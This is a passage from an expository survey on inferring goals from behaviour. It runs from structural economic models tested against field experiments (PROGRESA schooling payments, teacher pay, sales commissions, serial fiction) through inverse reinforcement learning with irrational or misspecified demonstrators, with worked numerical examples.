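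Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, inferred parents' preferences from the 186 control villages and from records that the other villages supplied before the payments began. Schools charged no fees, so the records contained no variation in the price of schooling. But a child at school gives up a wage, and wages vary. Todd and Wolpin explain the idea with a family that makes one decision about one child. If schooling is worth α + ε pesos to the parents, where ε is a normally distributed taste shock with standard deviation σ, and the child could earn w, the parents choose school when α + ε ≥ w. With a payment of b, they choose it when α + ε + b ≥ w. The share who attend is therefore

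F( (α + b − w)/σ ),

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. A payment of 1,000 pesos has the same effect as a wage 1,000 pesos lower.

For example, suppose half the children attend where the wage is 6,000 pesos a year, and 69% attend where it is 4,000. Then α is 6,000 and σ is 4,000. The observer can forecast that a payment of 1,000 pesos would raise attendance in the first village to 60%, although nobody there has received one. The forecast would be too low if parents in high-wage villages also care more about schooling. Attendance there would be high despite the wages, so the observer would underestimate how much wages, and therefore payments, affect attendance. Todd and Wolpin therefore rely on the distance from the village to a city, which they assume affects wages but not the taste for schooling.

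In Todd and Wolpin's full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, works for pay (from age 12) or stays at home. The reward depends on consumption, the number and ages of the children, their schooling and the value of having them at home. Families cannot save or borrow. Each belongs to one of three types, which differ in tastes and earning power and which the researchers cannot observe. The state includes every child's birth date and schooling, so Todd and Wolpin could not solve the problem for every state. They solved it at 2,500 points in each period and fitted a polynomial to the results.

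The sample included 1,362 landless families in the control villages and 1,949 in the others. The table compares forecast and observed attendance among children aged 12 to 15 after the payments began.

| Children in villages with payments | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All girls | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| All boys | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Girls behind in school for their age | 72.3% | 71.4% |
| Boys behind in school for their age | 72.9% | 71.6% |
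| Girls aged 14 and 15 | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| Boys aged 14 and 15 | 65.6% | 61.2% |

The forecast errors are largest for children whose attendance is least certain. Nearly all children under 12 attend school with or without a payment, so the forecast of 97% for them is a weak test of the model. Among children who were behind for their age and had already finished grade 6, the forecasts were too high by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

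Attendance levels are also easier to forecast than the effect of the payments, because most of these children would have gone to school anyway. The payments raised girls' attendance by 7.9 to 10.3 percentage points, depending on the comparison used, and the model's forecasts ranged from slightly below 7.9 to 10.1. The experiment found smaller effects for boys, most of them statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the model forecast effects about as large as for girls. This error isn't visible in the table, where forecast attendance for all boys is less than one point off. The boys' result may partly reflect chance, because in the full sample, which includes families with land, the payments helped boys about as much as girls.

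The forecast was not blind. Other researchers had written up the experiment's effects by 2000, and Todd and Wolpin chose the exact form of the reward partly by how well it fitted the untreated families. They left the results of the payments out of the estimation, so the model was not fitted to them. They also had to assume that the control families did not expect to join the programme later, and they support this by noting that the model fits the control villages about equally well before and after the payments started elsewhere. In the published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), they again conclude that the forecasts track the experimental results.

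### Programmes nobody tried

Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare programmes that the experiment did not include. The actual payments, if available throughout a marriage, would raise completed schooling by 0.54 years, from a little over six years. Paying only from grade 6 upwards would cut the cost per family from about 26,000 pesos to under 16,000, but would lose roughly 30% of the gain. This loss occurs even though most children finish the lower grades anyway, because payments for a younger child raise the family's income and make it easier to do without an older child's wage. Spending the savings on larger payments for the higher grades would produce a gain about 25% larger than the original programme's at the same cost. An unconditional grant of 5,000 pesos a year would cost about ten times as much as the original programme and achieve a fifth of the gain.

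The experiment gives more support to the forecast for larger payments in the higher grades, which resemble what the treated families received, than to the forecast for an unconditional grant. The grant forecast depends on how attendance responds to income alone, which the experiment did not vary separately. When Todd and Wolpin simulated families from the wedding onwards instead of one year ahead, simulated attendance without payments was 6 to 10 percentage points too low at ages 12 to 15, which weakens the long-run forecasts. The model also holds children's wages fixed. If a national programme took many children out of work, their wages would probably rise and draw some of them back to work.

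### Teachers and salespeople

Pay often depends on a running total, so the value of working today depends on what a person has done already and expects to do later. In *Incentives Work* (2012), Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan studied this in single-teacher village schools run by a charity in Rajasthan, India. In a randomly chosen half of the schools, the teacher had a pupil take a photograph at the start and end of each day with a camera that recorded the time. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month, plus 50 rupees for each day of attendance beyond the tenth. The others earned a flat 1,000 rupees. Teachers were absent 42% of the time in the ordinary schools and 21% in the schools with cameras.

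Duflo and colleagues studied teachers who earned an extra 50 rupees for each day they attended beyond the tenth in a month. A teacher with five days of attendance and four days left cannot reach the eleventh day, so coming in earns nothing extra. A teacher with nine days of attendance and three days left earns nothing for today itself, but attending today adds 50 rupees to the month's pay if the teacher also comes on the other two days. The researchers inferred how much teachers valued money and a day at home from such daily decisions. They estimated their model on these teachers, removed the daily pay from it and compared its forecast with attendance in schools that did not offer the daily pay. They also compared its forecasts with attendance after the charity running the schools changed the pay rule, and report that their preferred version did well in both.

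The treated teachers had both a camera and a new pay rule. Either could have improved attendance, and the experiment alone can't separate their effects. In the first comparison, if a model that contains only the pay rule can account for the whole difference in attendance, the camera probably did little apart from recording the days. Duflo and colleagues also used the model to compute which pay rule would achieve a given level of attendance at the lowest cost.

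In *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics* (2011), Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair studied three years of records on 87 salespeople at an American contact lens maker. Under the old pay plan, commission depended on quotas, and good sales in one period could raise the quota for the next. Salespeople therefore had a reason to hold back when a quota was out of reach or when a strong quarter would make the next one harder. Misra and Nair inferred how much each salesperson disliked effort and used their model to find a better plan. They then persuaded the firm to adopt it and helped introduce it. Sales behaviour changed as they had forecast, and revenue rose by 9%, or about 12 million dollars a year.

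This forecast was made before the change, and the firm had money at stake. But the new plan had no randomly chosen comparison group, so the 9% is a difference between two periods and includes the effect of anything else that changed between them, such as demand for contact lenses. The match between forecast and observed patterns of effort is better evidence for the model than the total, because a general rise in demand would not by itself remove the slack periods that quotas produce.

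### Readers of serial fiction

The study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) has the most flexible reward of the four, because it depends on the text of the chapters. Its anchor action, leaving the story for a reward of zero, lets adversarial IRL separate the reward term g from the shaping term h. For a reader who leaves, g is zero and h is zero at the end, so the classifier's f is −h(s). After training, f is the logarithm of the choice probability, so

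h(s) = −log π(leave|s) and g(s, read) = log π(read|s) + h(s) − γh(s′).

Suppose 10% of readers leave after chapter 1 and 20% of the rest leave after chapter 2, with γ = 0.9. Then h is 2.30 after chapter 1 and 1.61 after chapter 2, and the reward for reading chapter 2 is −0.11 + 2.30 − 1.45 = 0.75. If only 10% left after chapter 2, the reward would be 0.13. Either way, 90% of readers go on to chapter 2, but when more of them leave after it, they have less to look forward to afterwards, so more of the attraction must come from chapter 2 itself.

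The data covered 15 months of reading and payments. According to *Selected Abstracts*, a web page on which one of the researchers summarises the work, people who pay to read on at once and people who wait until an episode becomes free together account for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. The model forecasts that free access can lead the same reader to buy more later, that delays can shift reading towards paid episodes, and that content-based prices can raise revenue without reducing overall use.

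There is little evidence that these forecasts are right. Rawat and Rust write that the study, like Todd and Wolpin's, accurately predicted from a control group how a treated group changed in a field experiment, but they give neither the design nor any figures. The study's abstract describes the pricing forecasts but no experiment. *Selected Abstracts* describes a separate paper, with Vineet Kumar and Sudhir, on a natural experiment in which an American fiction platform shortened the wait for free episodes across 10,000 series with over a million users. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, while drastic cuts could reduce paid reading, especially in stories whose episodes did not strongly draw readers on to the next. This agrees in direction with the forecast that longer delays favour payment. But the second paper measures the effects by comparing matched cases before and after the change, and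 does not use them to check the first paper's numbers.

Setting the reward for leaving a story to zero is also safer for some forecasts than for others. A reader who leaves may start another story on the same platform, so leaving becomes less attractive if the platform raises all its prices, but not if it raises the price of only that story. After a platform-wide increase, a model that keeps the value of leaving at zero will overstate how many readers leave.

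### Forecasts without an inferred reward

A successful forecast is evidence for the inferred reward only if simpler methods would have done worse. Todd and Wolpin's one-decision example allows a simpler method. A family with income y and a school payment of b has y + b if the child goes to school and y + w if the child works for a wage of w. An untreated family with income y + b and a child's wage of w − b has the same two amounts. For example, a family with 12,000 pesos, a wage offer of 6,000 and a payment of 1,000 faces the same choice as an untreated family with 13,000 pesos and a wage offer of 5,000. An observer can forecast the treated family's choice from the choices of such untreated families, without estimating any reward.

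This method still assumes that families treat a peso from the programme like a peso of wages, and that tastes for schooling do not vary with income or wages. It also needs enough families with the right combinations of income and wages, and it ignores the effect of expected future payments. It would work least well for long-run effects and for a graduation bonus, where today's choice depends on decisions years ahead. Todd and Wolpin do not report how it compares with their full model, so their experiment does not show how much the inferred reward contributed to the one-year forecasts.

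Todd and Wolpin describe earlier tests that made such a comparison, with mixed results. In 1992, Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise used records from before 1982 to forecast how many workers at one firm would accept a new bonus for retiring. Their forward-looking model did better than a regression with no inferred preferences. In 1997, Keane and Wolpin estimated a model of young men's occupations and used it to forecast their later careers. It forecast white-collar work better than a model without preferences did, but blue-collar work worse. A version in which the men did not look ahead gave implausible forecasts.

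### How demanding the tests have been

Todd and Wolpin described out-of-sample tests of such models as sparse in 2003. In 2026, Rawat and Rust named only Todd and Wolpin's study and the fiction study as cases where a model predicted the behaviour of a treated group in a field experiment. The examples above add a few more, but there are still too few to estimate how often inferred rewards forecast correctly. They are also unlikely to be a fair sample, because a researcher whose forecast fails can revise the model until it succeeds, or drop the comparison, without readers knowing. Registering a forecast before the treated group's data exist would prevent this. Misra and Nair's project came closest, because the firm acted on the forecast first.

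The interventions were also closer to the original data than they may appear. PROGRESA was a new programme, but the model treated its payments as differences in wages, which families already faced. Teachers' pay and sales commissions are likewise sums of money added to the reward. As with the bonus for the student's job, every reward that fits the records gives the same forecast once the observer knows the value of money relative to the noise. The Mexican forecasts therefore test that value, the assumed form of the choice rule and the way parents look ahead. They provide little evidence about whether the reward would still hold if actions led to different outcomes, for example after a reform that halved the rate at which pupils fail a grade.

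*Binge Consumption of Online Content* (2017) models which courses Coursera users take, whether they watch a lecture or try a quiz, and how long they rest in between. It compares a short-sighted version of the model with one in which users look ahead to a limited extent, and simulates different release schedules. Coursera then switched from releasing the parts of a course in sequence to releasing them all at once, and the study checks its predictions against data from after the switch. Users who finished a lecture could now go straight to the next one instead of waiting, so the same action had a different result. However, Coursera did not assign the new schedule at random, and people who enrolled after the switch may have had different tastes from those who enrolled before it.

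## Inferring goals from people who do not act optimally

Most of the forecasts in those field experiments rest on the assumption that parents, teachers and salespeople look ahead, pick the best option, and depart from it only because of private shocks or random errors. But many human mistakes follow a pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. If an observer reads such a pattern as a preference, collecting more data will not correct the mistake.

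### Rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the person's policy. To isolate the problem, they suppose the observer already knows what the person does in every situation.

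Even if an observer has seen everything a person would do in every situation, any reward function is consistent with that behaviour when the person's planner, which maps reward functions to policies, is unknown. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and returns the observed policy. Observing more environments can remove most of the ambiguity when the demonstrator acts optimally, but it removes none here because the observed policy already includes what the person would do in them.

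Suppose a student studies when graduation is certain and takes the job when half the students fail. At least five pairs fit:

| How the student plans | Reward | How to help the student |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest discounted total | 0 for studying, 1 for the job, 2 for graduate work | Raise the chance of graduating |
| Picks the lowest discounted total | 0, −1 and −2 | Prevent the student from graduating |
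| Makes the same choices whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing makes any difference |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the student does, 0 otherwise | Leave the student alone |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the student does, 0 otherwise | Make the student do anything else |

All five predict the same behaviour from the student, so a forecaster could use any of them as long as the student keeps planning in the same way. They differ on what the student wants, and therefore on whether a change would leave the student better off. They also differ on what would happen if the student planned better.

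An assistant that knows nothing about the planner cannot avoid this risk by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. A program that shows people manipulative adverts has a similar problem. If someone then buys the product, they may have wanted it, or the advert may have led them into a bad decision, and the purchase is consistent with both.

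### Testing the argument from simplicity

Researchers often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A very short program can turn any fitting pair of planner and reward into the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code can also turn the policy into a planner that ignores its reward, or into a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. The absurd pairs built this way are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

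A sensible pair contains more information than the absurd ones because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, it would have to record why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The usual preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its description. If the information about mistakes takes 100 bits, the sensible pair starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely than the absurd ones.

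Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are complex. Their evidence is that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and between individuals, that one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating goals from mistakes. The conjecture is plausible for people, whose biases are numerous and irregular. It fails for a student who plans perfectly, because the three rewards and an instruction to maximise are probably the shortest description of the student's behaviour. The sensible pair is then about as simple as the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity does little to help choose between them.

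The argument from the pair with both signs reversed does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing the reward and the planner together adds at most a few symbols to the description, and may add none if the programming language has equally short commands for maximising and minimising. Armstrong and Mindermann treat small differences in length as unimportant, but ten extra bits would favour the sensible pair by about 1,000 to 1. The inference then depends on details of the language, which are a poor basis for deciding whether a student wants to graduate.

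Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner that ignores its reward is still among the simplest when the measure also includes running time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails too, because a planner that picks the highest immediate reward and a reward of zero are both trivial.

### Assumptions that choose between the pairs

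Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add normative assumptions, about what people want or how they go wrong, that no record of behaviour can supply. Asking people what they want helps only if we assume that they report their wishes more reliably than they pursue them, because an answer is another action, and a planner that always works against its own reward would also give the opposite of the true answer. This assumption is reasonable for a question such as whether the student wants to graduate, but less reasonable for fine comparisons, where the wording or order of the questions can change the answer.

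The way a person reaches a decision is also evidence of their goals. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who could inspect Alice's decision procedure could tell whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour, and so which reward she has. But the observer would need to know what each part of the procedure represents, which is difficult to work out when the procedure is in a brain.

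A third possibility is to learn how people plan from tasks where their reward is known, then apply this to tasks where it is unknown. Shah and colleagues worked on learning biases in a 2019 paper, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe from its anonymous draft. A flexible model of the planner starts as the softmax rule and then adapts to a demonstrator's systematic errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues concluded that learning general biases from demonstrations on similar tasks is difficult without prior knowledge. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the softmax starting point and the known rewards are both assumptions that do not come from the demonstrations.

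People infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree about them. In psychology, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed an explanation in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). An observer assumes that others plan fairly efficiently, and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from actions to goals:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose someone walks past a nearby café towards a more distant one. People who want the nearby café do this 5% of the time, and people who want the distant one do it 90% of the time. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person wants the distant café is 0.90/0.95, or about 95%. If the person then finds it closed and turns back, we conclude that they wanted it and wrongly believed it was open. Inverse planning can therefore infer beliefs as well as goals.

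Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some starting assumptions, and the belief that others plan sensibly is one such assumption. A model that reproduces people's judgements about a walker's goal shows how observers reason, but not that the walker had that goal.

### Which errors in the model matter

In practice, the observer's model of the demonstrator is only roughly right, and how much harm this does depends on the kind of error. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider an observer who has unlimited data but assumes a different model from the one that produced the behaviour. They ask whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one.

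Assuming perfect optimality leaves no room for error by the demonstrator. The softmax rule over the ordinary Q, as in Bayesian IRL, still leads to the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. For example, students who choose at random one time in five and otherwise optimally meet this condition.

Demonstrators who follow the soft Bellman equation may choose a worse action more often than a better one. Suppose an early job pays 2.5, and studying leads to a choice of three jobs that each pay 2, with no discounting. The early job is better, but an agent with an entropy bonus and σ = 1 values the three options at 2 + log 3 = 3.1 and studies 65% of the time. An observer who assumes the Bayesian rule, under which better actions are chosen more often, will wrongly conclude that studying leads to higher pay.

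With both softmax models, an observer who assumes the wrong noise scale still infers a reward that ranks every possible policy correctly. Suppose 69% of students study, and σ is 2 but the observer assumes 1. The observer then infers that studying has an advantage of 0.8 instead of 1.6, and halves all the other rewards too. The mistake matters once someone adds a reward of known size. A bonus of 0.5 for the job would reduce the share who study to 63%, but the observer would forecast 57%.

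Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. It shows that with any error in the discount factor, however small, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The only exception is a process in which actions do not affect the next state. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected that small errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities would probably do little harm.

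Reward shaping depends on the discount factor. Suppose students have γ = 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. The observed advantage of 0.8 for studying over the job also fits rewards of 90.8 for studying, 1 for the job and −100 for graduate work, because 90.8 − 89 − 1 = 0.8. With the correct discount factor, studying is worth 90.8 − 90 − 1 = −0.2 relative to the job, so the job is the better choice under these rewards.

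An observer would have to accept a reward of −100 for this to happen. If the reward for graduate work must lie between 1 and 3, the wrong discount factor changes the advantage by at most 0.03. Skalse and Abate point out that their analysis covers the worst case, in which a single bad pair of rewards rules out a guarantee. They add that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. An incorrect restriction, however, will exclude the true reward.

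The same thing happens when the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where an attempt to go right leads right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1, so the agent behaves identically under either. If the observer wrongly believes the grid is not slippery, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it.

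Skalse and Abate also prove that if the assumed model changes smoothly with the reward, a tiny error in the observed choice probabilities can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. For example, 50.5% of students study if studying is worth 0.02 more than the job, and 49.5% do if it is worth 0.02 less. The two cases are easy to confuse, but a student who follows the wrong advice loses only 0.02. The theorem counts this mistake as a complete reversal because its distance measure ignores the size of a reward.

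### Bounds and tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues are more hopeful, although they start with a bad case. They measure the gap between the assumed model and the demonstrator's real behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference in log probability between the two. For any data set with continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the recorded actions, where a very narrow peak adds almost nothing to the total probability but greatly changes the likelihood of the data. Real people are unlikely to be biased towards exactly the actions that a researcher happened to record.

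Their positive result requires the log probability of each action to curve downwards, by at least a fixed amount c, as the reward weights θ change. Roughly, this means that an action that becomes less attractive as a weight increases never becomes more attractive again. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

so improving the model of the person lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

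Suppose students have γ = 0.8, but the observer assumes 0.9 and knows the rewards for studying and the job. The advantage of studying is 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, so 65% study, and the observer infers that graduate work is worth 1.78 instead of 2. The KL divergence is 0.0045. If the reward must lie between 0 and 4, c is about 0.052 and the formula allows an error of up to 0.41. The actual error is 0.22.

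Whether this error affects forecasts depends on how the environment changes. If half the students fail, the observer forecasts the correct 45%, because only the product of the discount factor and the reward matters. If the degree takes twice as long, the graduate's reward is discounted twice, so 57% of students study, but the observer forecasts 61%. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the weights but not in later performance, because some new environments can amplify even a small error in the reward. They also assume that a single reward fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity due to shaping.

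Hong and colleagues then tested simulated biases in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They also used demonstrations by real people. Small errors in the assumed model of behaviour did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The real demonstrations are the most relevant evidence here because the researchers did not choose the bias in advance.

*Human irrationality* (2021) tests reward inference from biased demonstrators on randomly generated decision problems and in a simulated driving task. Inference was far worse when it assumed the softmax rule than when it used the correct model of the demonstrator. Knowing only the type of bias, and not its exact strength, was often enough to do much better than the softmax assumption.

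The student example shows why the type matters so much. If the students are short-sighted, with γ = 0.4, they value studying at 0.8 and the job at 1, so 45% study. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that graduate work is worth 0.89, less than the early job. An observer who knows that students are short-sighted but guesses γ = 0.5 gets 1.6, much closer to the true value of 2.

Hong and colleagues add that a demonstrator with a known bias can be even more informative than a perfect one, partly because the bias can reveal what optimal behaviour hides. For example, comparing patient and impatient students separates the reward for graduate work from the reward for studying.

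### When beliefs explain the mistake

Rawat and Rust describe both economic models and IRL as assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Someone with false beliefs can therefore choose badly while pursuing a sensible goal. Economists usually rule out false beliefs by assuming rational expectations. In their tennis study, Anderson and colleagues could instead infer players' beliefs, because an unusual goal could not plausibly explain a professional's poor choice of serves.

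Suppose a tennis player wins 60% of points when serving wide and 66% when serving down the middle, but serves each way half the time. An observer who doesn't know the player's reward could explain this by a liking for wide serves. An observer who knows the player wants to win concludes instead that the player thinks both serves work equally well. After seeing the statistics, a player with this false belief will serve down the middle more often, at least until opponents adjust, while a player who enjoys wide serves will not change. Other explanations remain possible, such as a sore shoulder that makes one serve painful.

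Observing a person act under a known reward also shows us only how they plan for that reward. To use the server's beliefs to infer goals in another setting, such as how much a player values avoiding injury in practice matches, we must assume that the beliefs are the same there.

People may also lack information because paying attention takes effort. A viewer who skips a video may dislike it or may not have noticed it. Hoiles and colleagues (2020) applied a model of limited attention to YouTube users' comments and found it consistent with the behaviour of most groups of users. This good fit does not rule out other explanations, because researchers can adjust both the reward and the limits on attention to fit the data. A stronger test would make a video more prominent while keeping its content the same, which would change the behaviour of viewers who had not noticed it much more than that of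 viewers who dislike it.

### Demonstrators who teach

A demonstrator who knows that a machine is learning may act differently in order to be understood. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The paper shows that the person's best strategy in this game is not always the one that would be best if they were acting alone.

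Suppose a person values a delivery to depot A at 0.48 and one to depot B at 0.52. The person makes two deliveries while a robot watches, and the robot can then make either 80 deliveries to one depot or 45 to each. A person who thinks only about their own deliveries takes both to B, for a total of 1.04 instead of the 1.00 from one delivery to each. If the robot initially considered all values from 0 to 1 equally likely for A, it concludes that the value is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then makes 80 deliveries to B, which are worth 41.6 to the person, although 45 deliveries to each depot would have been worth 45.

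The person should therefore deliver one parcel to each depot. This reduces the immediate reward by 0.04 but increases later reward by 3.4, because it shows the robot that the two depots are worth nearly the same. If the robot expects to be taught, it will interpret two deliveries to B as a signal that B is worth much more than A, so the person should deliver both parcels to B only if A is worth less than about 0.44.

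A robot can infer the wrong preferences if it misjudges whether a person is teaching. It will read too much into the choices of someone who is just working if it expects teaching, and it will take a deliberate lesson as a literal record of what the person prefers if it expects ordinary behaviour. The game also assumes that the person plans well enough to teach, so it does not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

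### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues avoid a detailed model of mistakes altogether by keeping every reward that respects a stated limit on each demonstrator's shortfall.

Suppose the observer knows that a group of students, of whom 69% study and the rest take a job, is on average within 0.25 of optimal. If studying is better than the job by a, the group loses 0.31a on average, so a is at most 0.81. If the job is better by b, the group loses 0.69b, so b is at most 0.36. This does not show which option is better. Suppose a second group, of whom 95% study, is within 0.05 of optimal. The job can then be better by at most about 0.05. Together the groups come close to showing that studying is better, although neither is optimal.

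Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under the remaining rewards. The first applies when the demonstrators' behaviour, mixed in suitable proportions, comes close to optimal. The second applies when the demonstrators may all be far from optimal but their behaviour is varied enough to rule out each seriously wrong reward. It also requires the stated limits to be nearly exact for the demonstrators who rule out these rewards, so an observer has to know fairly precisely how badly they did.

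Kim and colleagues argue that likelihood methods such as maximum-entropy IRL tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it is a common mistake. Methods that learn from a ranking of demonstrators cannot use two demonstrators who are equally good but skilled at different things. They construct examples in which both kinds of method keep a fixed error while the error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small. Their method also did better than the alternatives in experiments on a grid world and on training language models.

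The result depends heavily on the stated limits. If the observer had wrongly assumed that the 69% group was within 0.1 of optimal, the advantage of studying could be at most 0.32, which excludes the true value of 0.8. The observer could not detect this mistake from the data, because some rewards would still satisfy both limits. The limits therefore have to come from outside the demonstrations, for example from test scores or tasks with a known reward.
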